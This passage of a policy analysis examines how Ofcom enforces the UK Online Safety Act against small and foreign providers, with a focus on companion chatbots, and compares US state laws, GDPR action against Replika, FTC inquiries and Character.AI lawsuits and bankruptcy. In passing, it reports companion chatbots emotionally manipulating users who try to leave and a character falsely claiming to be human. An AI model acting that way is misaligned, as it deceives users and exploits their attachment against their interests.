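A case against a large service can also settle questions for smaller ones. In September 2026 Ofcom began investigating Pornhub, which had started relying on Apple's age signals in May. Ofcom was concerned that Pornhub's provider might not have examined Apple's method carefully enough before adopting it. The investigation does not cover how Apple runs its checks. A companion provider that hopes to save money by accepting an age signal from a phone should watch this case and, in the meantime, record why it trusts the signal.

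Choosing services by audience size suits a regulator with limited staff, but it can miss a small service that is unusually dangerous. Ofcom created its "Small but Risky Services" taskforce for this reason. One of the taskforce's programmes concerns services whose main purpose is to spread harmful material, such as content about suicide, eating disorders or serious violence. Reed Smith reports that the taskforce had contacted the providers of 14 such services between its launch in July 2025 and late August 2026, or about one a month. Ofcom reported "good progress" with most of them.

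Companion apps do not fit this programme well, because spreading harmful material is not their main purpose. The taskforce also defines "small" by the number of users. A company with seven staff and 300,000 UK users might have too many users to count as small and still be overlooked next to Pornhub or X. Ofcom could easily fix this by giving the taskforce a list of companion providers within the Act's scope and asking each for its risk assessment.

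### Results without an investigation

Ofcom often tries to persuade a company before it opens a case. In April 2026 it told Mega, which runs the file-sharing service Transfer.it, that it was worried about the risk of child sexual abuse images. Mega revised its risk assessment and began comparing uploads with known abuse images. Ofcom announced in September that it would take no further action for the time being. The company fixed the problem in about five months, less time than any of the four fines took.

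Ofcom's campaign against intimate images shared without consent has worked in much the same way. Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high risk. Several adopted a system for detecting known images, and several others blocked UK users. By late October, Ofcom had opened investigations into two more adult services, which it did not name. Ofcom says voluntary engagement is often the quickest way to protect people, and these examples support that claim.

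This approach would suit many small companion providers. A founder who has never heard of the Online Safety Act needs a clear letter and a deadline more than a fine. But when discussions are private and no decision is published, outsiders cannot tell whether Ofcom asked for enough, and other providers do not find out what it accepted.

In September 2026 Ofcom published a survey of 125 services, of which 87% knew about the Act but only 67% had completed an illegal content risk assessment. Only 41% used an age assurance method that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, though some may not have been required to. The sample was not representative, and the services reported on their own conduct. Companies that agree to answer a regulator's questions are probably more compliant than those that don't.

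The companies that Ofcom regulates fund this work through fees. In October 2026 Ofcom published its first list of companies that had told it they were liable and had been invoiced for 2026/27. Fines go to the Treasury, as Ofcom (2026) explained when it announced the penalty for First Time Videos. Ofcom therefore gains no income by pursuing a rich company rather than a dangerous one. It also recovers nothing directly when it spends a year pursuing a webmaster who never pays.

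More money would not let Ofcom regulate chatbots that the Act does not cover, but Ofcom can still study them. In June 2026 it announced research into how AI chatbot services handle sign-up, respond to prompts and offer safety features. If ministers bring standalone chatbots under the Act in 2027, Ofcom could use this research to decide which providers to contact first. It would be taking on chatbot regulation while also preparing for the government's ban on social media for under-16s.

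### Is Ofcom too slow or too cautious?

In 2026, Parliament heard criticism that Ofcom interprets its powers too narrowly. For example, Damian Collins complained about the duty to search for illegal content, and Lorna Woods said Ofcom's codes concentrate on what the Act specifically mentions.

The cases in the table fit Woods' description. All began with age checks, and none dealt with how a service keeps people using it or the replies its software generates. This is partly because Parliament set a firm deadline for age checks and made a failure easy to recognise, while a duty to make a service "safe by design" is much harder to enforce against an unwilling company. Ofcom also says that any change to its powers is a matter for government and Parliament. That is a fair answer for private text companions, which the Act doesn't cover, but a weaker one for Joi.com, because Ofcom already had the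 power to demand the site's risk assessment.

The complaint about pace is strongest where a provider stays online and ignores the law. First Time Videos remained in breach for a year after Ofcom opened its investigation, and Ofcom imposed no penalty in that time. Ofcom might have moved faster, since it noticed the paywall in August 2025 but did not formally ask which payment methods the sites accepted until December. But if Ofcom rushes, an appeal could overturn a badly prepared decision, and a small company may not have enough time to find a lawyer. Six months from opening a case to a decision seems a realistic target for a simple breach such as a missing age check, because Ofcom came close to that with Itai Tech.

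A companion provider could change a great deal or disappear within six months. Ofcom should therefore seek useful changes early, as it did with Transfer.it, and save long investigations for companies that refuse to make them.

### Are children seeing less harmful content?

Ofcom published its first statutory report on content harmful to children on 22 October 2026. According to Reed Smith's summary, most children reported seeing harmful content online within a four-week period, and Ofcom found no significant change in the nine months after the child safety duties began. Ofcom called this "concerning". This is a serious finding for a law that mainly promised to make the internet safer for children.

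The duties may still have had an effect. Exposure might have risen without the Act, and there was no comparable group of British children outside it to test this. A survey can also miss a small improvement, and children may not remember or recognise everything they saw. The comparison covers only the first nine months after the duties began on 25 July 2025, so it ends in about April 2026, before Ofcom fined First Time Videos, Fapello and Xgroovy.

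The finding also does not necessarily conflict with Ofcom's conclusion, in its July 2026 report, that age checks had done a lot to protect children. Age checks can keep children off pornography sites while their social media feeds still show them violence or posts about self-harm. "Harmful content" covers all of these, so a large improvement in one place could have little effect on the share of children who see anything harmful in a month.

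The report contains even less information about companion chatbots. Few children use them, so an overall measure of exposure would hardly change even if every companion became safe. Counting harmful messages would also miss a child's growing dependence on a character. To find out whether regulation helps these children, Ofcom would need to follow companion users over time and ask about their sleep, friendships and mood as well as what they had seen.

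For the part of the report that concerns AI, Ofcom tested generative AI and ordinary search tools. It found that 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites that appeared to have neither age checks nor a UK block, and the figure for gore was 29.8%. The researchers used developer versions of the tools, so the figures do not measure what children see in the finished products. They still suggest a risk for companions that search the web, because many small providers build their apps on similar developer versions.

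Ofcom recommended adding body stigma and depression content to the Act's list of content harmful to children. It did not recommend adding chatbot content, because new legislation may deal with it. Ministers' power under the Crime and Policing Act does not extend to content that is harmful but legal, so to cover that content they would have to use their separate powers over children's wellbeing or ask Parliament for a new law.

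## Reaching providers abroad

By 6 October 2026, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling more than £7 million on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act. Two of the providers had paid. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The payments came to £135,000, about 2% of the total. This equals the combined fines of Itai Tech and First Time Videos, both of which now block UK users.

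Griffiths explained that Ofcom's early cases concentrated on small services with particular risks, and that the vast majority of these operate from overseas. Larger companies will probably pay fines more often, because they tend to have assets in the UK. But foreign providers will remain a large part of Ofcom's work. Smith cites a government estimate that 75,000 of the 100,000 providers covered by the Act are outside the UK.

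### Collecting a fine

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can ask a UK court for a judgment that the company owes the money, then send bailiffs to seize property. A seven-person companion chatbot company abroad may have nothing in the UK to seize, because it rents its servers, licenses or downloads its model, and sells subscriptions over the internet.

Ofcom then has to find out who owns the company and where the money is. Griffiths told the Lords that some providers deliberately register in places where companies have to disclose very little. Ofcom often needs help from foreign law enforcement or private investigators. Even they may find only a webmaster who, like Fapello's, will not give a name.

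Next, Ofcom has to serve legal documents on the owner, which means delivering them in a way that a court will accept. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster* describes how the American image board 4chan objected that Ofcom had emailed its notices and bypassed the treaty on legal assistance between the US and the UK. A provider that wins this argument may never have to address whether it broke the law.

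Finally, a court where the provider has its assets must agree to recognise the UK judgment. Lawyers in two countries could easily cost more than Ofcom would recover from a fine the size of Itai Tech's £55,000. Ofcom says it has started trying to recover every overdue fine, but its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that it will eventually have to give up on the money where foreign courts obstruct it (Byrne, 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*).

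An unpaid fine can still cause trouble for a founder who hopes to attract investors, sell the business or open a London office, because they would have to deal with the debt. A hobbyist with an anonymous website has much less reason to worry about it.

### 4chan and Kiwi Farms against Ofcom

4chan and Kiwi Farms, an American discussion forum, tried to stop Ofcom before it could collect anything. On 27 August 2025 they asked a federal court in Washington to declare, in effect, that the Act was unenforceable against them, according to Covington's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025).

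4chan and Kiwi Farms operate entirely in the US, so they argued that British law did not bind them. Their other main argument was that Ofcom's threats and fines amounted to foreign judgments restricting speech that American law protects, as Court Watch's *4chan and Kiwi Farms sue the UK over its age verification law* reports.

Ofcom's case for regulating 4chan depends on the site's UK audience. According to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), which reproduces parts of the ruling, 4chan had told advertisers that it had over 20 million monthly visitors and that more than 7% of its users were in the UK, its second-largest national share after the US. In Ofcom's view, a company that sells access to a British audience has to follow British rules for that audience wherever its offices are. The same reasoning would apply to an American companion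 app with paying customers in the UK.

The free speech argument is stronger against some of Ofcom's demands than others. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* covered an unanswered demand for information, a missing risk assessment, a lack of age checks, and the duties on illegal content. Writing a risk assessment does not directly silence anyone, but 4chan could answer that it is only the first step towards removing posts that are lawful in the US.

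Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026 without ruling on the companies' objections, because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued, according to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026). The law makes an exception for commercial activity, but the judge found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator, not as a business. The companies had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could still raise their objections in the British courts, or in the US if Ofcom ever tried to collect its fines there.

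Judge Contreras also noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, citing a 1995 case in which a court rejected a British judgment on free speech grounds. American courts also don't necessarily have to enforce foreign judgments that are penal, which punish someone instead of compensating a victim.

Byrne, who represents 4chan, concludes that Ofcom "can't enforce the Online Safety Act in America". This goes further than the judge did. The judge's remarks were not part of the decision, and the first point applies only if the companies are right about the Constitution. The point about penal judgments is probably the bigger problem for Ofcom. It does not depend on a free speech argument, so an American companion provider could use it against a fine for lacking age checks or not finishing a risk assessment.

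Congress could make Ofcom's position worse. Byrne, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), says two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would each remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in September and let Americans sue foreign regulators over their orders. If either passed, Ofcom might hesitate to write to a small American company at all, because even a routine demand for information could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

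For now, outright refusal seems rare. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. The others have not necessarily complied, and some may have blocked British visitors. But many American companies seem willing to deal with Ofcom even though it would struggle to collect a fine from them.

Byrne accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to block 4chan within its own borders, though 4chan will not help. The Act lets Ofcom seek such a block.

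### How business disruption measures work

Business disruption measures are court orders against the companies that a provider depends on. Only Ofcom can apply for them, and only when the Act covers the provider's service. They therefore cannot be used against a private text companion outside the Act, even a dangerous one.

The first kind is a service restriction order, under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom must show that the provider has broken an enforceable duty and that the breach is continuing. It must also show one of the following:

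- The provider has ignored changes that Ofcom ordered in a final decision.
- It has not paid a fine for the breach, and Ofcom's decision did not order any changes.
- It would probably ignore an order from Ofcom.
- The breach or the risk to people in the UK is serious enough to justify going to court before the usual procedure has finished.

There is a separate route for a provider that ignores a formal notice about terrorism or child sexual abuse content.

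The court must then find that the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must consider the rights of the provider, the companies that would have to act and the service's UK users. If it agrees to the order, it can require a payment firm, search engine, social network or advertising company to withdraw its services, even if that means ending a contract.

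The second kind is an access restriction order, under section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It can require internet providers to block a website, or require app stores to stop offering an app. Ofcom must show that the milder service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm, or would probably fail to.

Each kind of order has an interim version for urgent cases. An interim access order lasts until its expiry date or until the court decides on the full application, whichever comes first. In some cases, the court can make an order without warning the provider.

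These rules would be easier to apply to an app whose characters repeatedly gave children instructions for suicide, which would pose an obvious risk of significant harm, than to a company that had only failed to write up its risk assessment. In the second case, Ofcom would have to connect the missing document to a danger on the service.

The court would also have to consider the adults who would suddenly lose their companion. Every order must set a compliance date, so a judge could give users a few weeks to save their conversations, unless the danger was too urgent.

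Ofcom does not appear to have applied for any of these orders by early December 2026. It did not rule out asking a court to block X over Grok's images but warned of a "high bar", according to MLex's *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) reports that Ofcom had threatened 4chan with an order and announced on 13 May that it was preparing an application against a suicide forum.

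### Which suppliers a companion app needs

A provider that ignores Ofcom may still depend on companies that will comply with it. The table lists a companion app's main suppliers. The Act gives the first five rows as examples. It does not mention cloud hosts or model suppliers, but section 144 covers any service that "facilitates" the regulated one, directly or indirectly, which seems broad enough to include both.

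| Supplier | Can a UK court order it to act? | How the provider might get round the order |
|---|---|---|
| Card networks and payment firms | Yes | Take cryptocurrency or offer the app free |
| Advertising networks | Yes | Charge subscriptions |
| Search engines and social networks | Yes | Rely on direct links and existing users |
| App stores | Yes, with an access restriction order | Move to a website |
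| Internet providers | Yes, with an access restriction order | Open a copy of the site at a new address, or tell users to get a VPN |
| Cloud hosts | Probably | Move to another host or buy servers |
| Model suppliers | Probably | Download an open-weight model |

The developer of an open-weight model has published the model itself, so anyone can run a copy. Once a provider has downloaded it, nobody can take it away. The community models that Chub AI ran are open-weight. Nomi mostly used unmodified commercial models, so it would have much more to lose if its suppliers cut off its access.

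Ordering a model supplier to cut off a companion app is a clumsy remedy, though, because an order must affect only UK users as far as possible. A card network can refuse payments from British cards, and an app store can remove an app from its British shop. But a model supplier receives text from the app's servers and may not know whether a user is in the UK. A court might reasonably refuse to cut off all the app's users to protect the British ones.

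Payment firms and app stores are the best way to put pressure on a typical subscription app, because the big ones do a lot of business in the UK and have good reason to obey its courts. The Act also lets courts make orders against suppliers abroad, but a small foreign host with no British business could ignore an order as easily as the provider could.

An order could affect two companies very differently even if they had the same number of British users. A company that sells a $9.99 subscription through the app stores and licenses its model from a large American developer could lose most of its British income within days. A second company might run an open-weight model on its own website, take cryptocurrency and rent servers from whichever host checks its customers least. Almost the only order that would affect it is a block by internet providers, which some of its customers would get round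 with a VPN. The orders would therefore have more force against the first company, which is also more likely to answer Ofcom's letters and so less likely to need an order.

Suppliers sometimes act without an order. Major search engines removed links to the suicide forum after Ofcom investigated it. In July, Ofcom confirmed to internet providers that its rules on treating web traffic equally allow their content filters to block suicide material. Informal pressure could also lead an app store to remove a dangerous companion app. This is faster than going to court, but nobody has to consider the app's users or hear the provider's side first.

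### Why the suicide forum was not blocked

The suicide forum was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Act, and campaigners have linked it to more than 130 deaths in the UK. It is not a chatbot, but its case shows how a provider can avoid a court order without paying its fine or making its service safer.

After Ofcom began its investigation, the forum tried to block access from the UK. Ofcom monitored the block and became concerned that it didn't work or that the forum wasn't maintaining it consistently. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the American provider £950,000, told it to comply and warned that Ofcom would next apply for a court order.

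The forum then closed a gap that had let registered British users log in without a VPN. On 20 July, Ofcom concluded that the vast majority of UK users could no longer get in without one, although a very small number of existing members still could for technical reasons. The breach had therefore ended, and Ofcom no longer had grounds for a court order.

The fine remained unpaid, but non-payment alone is not grounds for an order under section 144, which covers unpaid fines only where the original breach is still going on. Ofcom also considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum reopened to British users, but found that the Act provides no way to make one. Ofcom could not prosecute the provider either.

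Neither Ofcom nor a British court can close a website globally, so the suicide forum can still publish its guides to suicide for the rest of the world. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned this outcome, and their anger is easy to understand. But if every regulator could close websites globally, an American companion app would have to follow the strictest rules of any country.

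### Geo-blocking

Ofcom has always accepted geo-blocking as an alternative to safety measures. The provider compares each visitor's internet address with a list of addresses by country and refuses visitors who appear to be in the UK. A companion chatbot company could set this up in an afternoon. It should also block people in the UK from using existing accounts, because the forum did not do this and its members still had a way in.

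The cost of leaving depends mainly on how many British customers the provider has. If each of Novi's 100,000 to 300,000 UK users brought in about $1.50 a year, as Character.AI's did, leaving would have cost Novi between $150,000 and $450,000 a year. Checking every user's age would have cost between $35,000 and $105,000, at 35 cents each, the middle estimate in the earlier example. On these rough figures, it made sense for Novi to stay.

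By contrast, 5,000 British users would bring a company about $7,500 a year, which might not pay for the 20 to 28 staff days that Tansy's risk assessments took. A sensible founder might well leave Britain, even if the app was fairly safe. The British market would then lose many small providers for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous their apps are.

A geo-block protects most people in one country. If a provider blocks the UK, teenagers in Ireland can still use its chatbots, and so can British teenagers with a VPN. When Chub AI left Australia, its characters remained available everywhere else.

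A provider can also remove a block as quickly as it imposed one. Kiwi Farms blocked British visitors to stay outside the Act and later let them back in, according to Taylor Wessing's *4chan and Kiwifarms plead the First, the Fourth and the Fifth Amendments* (2025). Ofcom has promised to monitor the suicide forum and act quickly if it reopens. Regular monitoring is realistic for one notorious website, but it would be much harder for dozens of companion apps that have left the UK, any of which could return under a different name.

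### The changes Ofcom suggests

Ofcom's chair told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that the regulator would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and might ask the government for more powers. Griffiths had offered the Lords five ideas two weeks earlier.

The first is to let Ofcom seek an order when a breach has stopped but could easily resume. A court could then have added a block that the suicide forum could not remove to the forum's own geo-block. The case for such an order is strong when a provider has a record of faulty blocks or has returned after leaving, but much weaker for a small companion company that withdrew in good faith because it could not afford to comply. If that company wanted to return a year later with proper age checks, it would first have to persuade a court to lift the order.

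Griffiths also suggests allowing orders against a provider solely for not paying a fine. Ofcom could then cut off the provider's British income or block its service. This would give Ofcom some power over a company that has fixed its service and stayed in the UK but refuses to pay. It would do little about one that has already left, since there is no British income to cut off. Oddly, a court might also block a companion service that had become safe because its provider hadn't paid a fine from when it was unsafe. Restricting payments would be a better first step than a block, as it would put pressure on the company while free users kept their companions.

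To get an interim order, Ofcom must currently show that a breach is likely and that the danger is too serious to wait for the end of its investigation. Griffiths says in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Under the third proposal, Ofcom would need to show only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. Byrne describes interim orders as "more or less unilateral censorship powers", but the Act already provides for them and a court would still decide whether to grant one.

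The lower threshold risks mistakes, particularly with chatbots. A few alarming screenshots might give Ofcom grounds for suspicion, even if the replies they show were rare accidents or the user had spent hours provoking them. An interim order could put a small company out of business before Ofcom finished testing the app. A short time limit and a quick hearing for the provider would reduce this risk.

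The fourth idea concerns mirror sites, copies of a blocked website at new addresses. Ofcom wants the law to state clearly that a court can make a "dynamic order", which covers new sites with the same content or branding without a fresh application. This seems the easiest of the five changes to defend, because the court will already have considered the service. But a companion app provider could keep its model and system prompts, rename the characters and redraw their portraits, and it would then be debatable whether the new site had the same content.

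All four changes would leave the decision with a court, which Griffiths says prevents "particularly speedy action". The fifth would let Ofcom itself order a provider to take temporary action in an urgent case, with limits and safeguards. Ofcom might, for example, tell Tansy to withdraw a popular character that was encouraging suicide while it investigated. Tansy would probably obey. A provider that already ignores Ofcom's letters could ignore this order too, so the power would help most with companies that are slow or careless but willing to cooperate.

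New powers would not solve every problem, because Ofcom has not yet used the ones it has. The political website Guido Fawkes, which Tsai quotes, reported from the October hearing that three of the fined sites were still running unchanged. If so, their breaches are continuing and at least one condition for a court order is already met. Ofcom may have good reasons to wait, such as weak evidence of harm or fear of losing the first case. But winning a court order against one of those sites would do more to show foreign providers the risk of ignoring Ofcom than another uncollected fine would.

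### How eSafety reaches foreign companies

Australia faces the same difficulty in collecting money. eSafety obtained a A$650,000 penalty against X Corp, but X Corp argued its case in the Australian courts. An Argentine company that makes fake nude images, like the one eSafety ordered to comply in May, could refuse to appear. An Australian judge could still penalise it, but eSafety would then have to find its assets and persuade a foreign court to help.

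eSafety has a somewhat easier route to the companies in between. Australia's Online Safety Act brought app stores and search engines into its scheme for harmful content, so the regulator can deal with some of them directly instead of asking a court for each order. A draft bill that the Australian Government published in September 2026 would extend this approach to fake nudes. If eSafety had reasonable grounds to believe that an app or website was designed mainly to make them, or that people mainly used it for that, it could send a removal notice to an app store or search engine.

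This would be quicker than the British procedure and would not depend on finding the developer. But the test depends on an app's main purpose, so it would probably miss a companion app that offers fake nudes as one feature among many. The notices also would not stop people from visiting a website whose address they already knew.

Australia's power to order internet providers to block material is narrower than the UK's. eSafety can use it only for limited periods during a crisis, against material that shows or promotes extreme violence. It would not cover a companion website that encouraged a teenager to starve. A British court could in principle block a companion website that kept breaking the law and posed a risk of significant harm.

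## Other laws that reach companion chatbots

Much of the legal pressure on Character.AI before its bankruptcy came from families and American states, which relied on consumer protection and liability law rather than an online safety act. Data protection authorities and the EU's AI rules can also reach companion providers, and some American states have had laws specifically for these products since late 2025. None of these laws depends on whether users can share content with one another.

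### American laws on companions

California's law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025). Anyone who makes one available to users in California has to comply, however small the company. The law excludes chatbots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service, but it would cover all four invented apps, including the private text companion that falls outside the UK's Online Safety Act.

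The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 13 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a provider to:

- say clearly that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human;
- have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the protocol;
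- remind users it knows are children, at least every three hours of continuous chat, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those children sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

From 1 July 2027, providers must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees.

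New York's law is shorter and took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to provide a companion without a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. The app must also tell users that they are talking to AI at the start of a session and every three hours, as RCBizJournal reports. This applies to adults as well as children. Users cannot sue under this law, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a breach. A 20-day breach could cost $300,000, the annual revenue of the app with 200,000 users in the earlier age-check example.

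Most of these duties are easy to meet. Tansy could add a disclosure, a timer and a crisis referral in a few days. eSafety found that Nomi did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm. Soon afterwards, Nomi would have had to do so in New York.

The three-hour reminder seems much less useful, because a teenager who talks to a character for 40 minutes every night might never see it. California's rules for children also depend on what the provider knows, so a provider that doesn't ask about age might have fewer duties to a child than one that checks.

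Ten more states have since passed companion chatbot laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol. Of the ten newer laws, Hawaii's is already in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. Ten of the 12 laws have extra protections for children, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement. Those rules come much closer to addressing the clingy goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues measured than anything in the Online Safety Act does, but they don't cover adults.

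The laws differ in ways that matter to a small company. Washington's law requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly telling any user that it is human, which would plainly cover the character on Nastia that called itself "fully flesh and blood". Oregon's requires clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should respond to a user who remains suicidal after it has offered help, and Tansy would probably have to pay a consultant for that. Colorado's requires commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages.

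Connecticut's law may be the hardest to meet. It forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to children if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Almost any language model can give a harmful reply if a user tries hard enough to get one, so a cautious provider might decide that the only safe option is to exclude children. That would require age checks, which small companies struggle to afford.

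Definitions also leave a gap for the largest companies. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state bills to exempt some of their key products. If they succeed, the rules could bind a seven-person companion company but not the general assistants that most children have their personal conversations with.

California's and New York's laws are new, and neither appears to have led to a published penalty by early December 2026. Nobody therefore knows how a court would count "violations" or how good a suicide protocol has to be. The states have an advantage over Ofcom because Character.AI and Luka, the maker of Replika, are based in California, where the state's courts can reach their offices and bank accounts. But an anonymous webmaster abroad would be as hard for California to find as for Ofcom.

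### China's draft rules

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed more detailed rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The draft rules would bar providers from designing their services to replace human relationships or create dependence. They would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave an emotional companion, and a human to take over if a user expressly threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a companion for emotional support.

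The rule on leaving directly addresses chatbots that manipulate users who try to say goodbye, and it protects adults too. A small company would find it harder to have a person available day and night to take over conversations.

The draft also required a security assessment of any service that reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Unlike the EU's exemption for small platforms, that threshold depends on audience size. But the state that proposed it closely controls political speech. The draft prohibited content that endangered national security or spread rumours, and a provider would have to police private conversations for both.

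### Data protection and the Replika case

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika long before Ofcom investigated a companion app. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot reply to a message without processing it, so such an order in effect requires the provider to suspend the service in that country.

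The Garante was worried that Replika could affect the mood of children and emotionally fragile people. It also found that the app had no age check, although Luka said it was not for children. But the legal case rested on data protection. In a decision of 10 April 2025, the Garante found that at the time of its order Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately informed users about this, and had no way of verifying age. It fined Luka €5 million. It also said that the age checks Luka had since introduced were still deficient, and it opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the model behind Replika.

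The Garante could order an immediate stop to the processing because it saw an urgent risk, but the fine took another 26 months.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applied to Luka even though it had no office in the EU, because the law covers foreign companies that offer services to people there. A company with a main office in one member state deals mostly with that country's authority. If a company has no EU office, any national authority can act against it, as Italy's did. When collecting the fine, Italy's authority would face the same difficulties that Ofcom has had abroad.

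The GDPR has no general exemption for small companies. It gives extra protection to data about health and sex life, which many companion chats contain. It also governs fine-tuning models on users' conversations, a practice that Chai, Character.AI and Nomi described to eSafety. The UK kept the core of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so its data protection regulator could examine a private text companion today, without waiting for ministers to extend the Online Safety Act.

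Privacy law only indirectly addresses users' relationships with chatbots, though. Even if Replika had obtained proper consent, explained its data use clearly and checked ages well, its characters could still have made an adult feel guilty about logging off.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 11 September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions.

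The FTC's questions suited companion chatbots better than much of the Online Safety Act does. It asked how the companies made money from engagement, how they designed and approved characters, how they tested for harm to children before and after release, and what they did with personal information from conversations. It used a power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect a particular company of breaking the law. The FTC can use the answers in a public report or a later case, but the orders do not require a company to change anything.

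Character.AI was the only one of the seven companies whose main business was companionship. Choosing these companies makes sense if the FTC wants to learn about the products most children use, but it gives Nomi or Chub AI little reason to think the FTC is watching them.

### Families and states in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, arguing among other things that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech.

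This avoids the hardest problem with illegal content. Garcia did not need to show that a character, its creator or the company intended to encourage suicide. A jury could have considered months of conversation as a whole, instead of judging each message, and asked whether the company had designed the app with reasonable care.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case before a jury could decide it, and the court gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reports that the defendants, who included Character.AI's two founders, also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The settlements may have been good for the families, but other companion providers still have no verdict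 on which design choices are unsafe.

States have brought their own cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026, a day after the settlement appeared in court records. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) describes five claims, including that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material, and that it collected children's data without parental consent. The state also objects to characters that called themselves therapists and doctors. It is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations.

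Suing the founders could matter more for a small company than for a large one. A founder can close a failed company and start another, but closing the first does not end a claim against the founder personally.

American states are also willing to share the work of bringing lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and large identical passages. Sharing lawyers and text would make a case against a small provider cheaper too, but so far the states have mostly worked together against famous companies.

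Private suits are even more likely to target defendants with money. Garcia could sue Google as well as Character.AI. A family that sued an uninsured company of seven people might win and collect almost nothing. Lawyers for injured families usually take a share of the money recovered, so that family might not find a lawyer. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest for some of the companies that most need a reason to be careful.

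### What happens when the company runs out of money

Lawsuits were not the main reason Character.AI lost money. Its court filings, reported by 404 Media and summarised by Bot Mutiny, show that it spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, so it would have made a loss even with no employees, lawsuits or regulators.

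Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company, and the people who brought them usually have to wait for payment alongside other creditors. A state can generally continue a case to enforce its laws, but cannot simply collect the money it wins. According to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so the buyer would not take on the old debts.

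On 2 December 2026, Character.ai announced two winning bids. A company called Smirks and Pangs offered more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the app, the brand and the AI models, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The cash from the two bids equalled about five months of the company's recent losses. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

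Users' conversations were part of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says the data include private chats about mental health and relationships. In October, 40 attorneys general asked for privacy and child safety protections in any deal, and pointed out that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on what children could do. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) found that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions. By December, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale.

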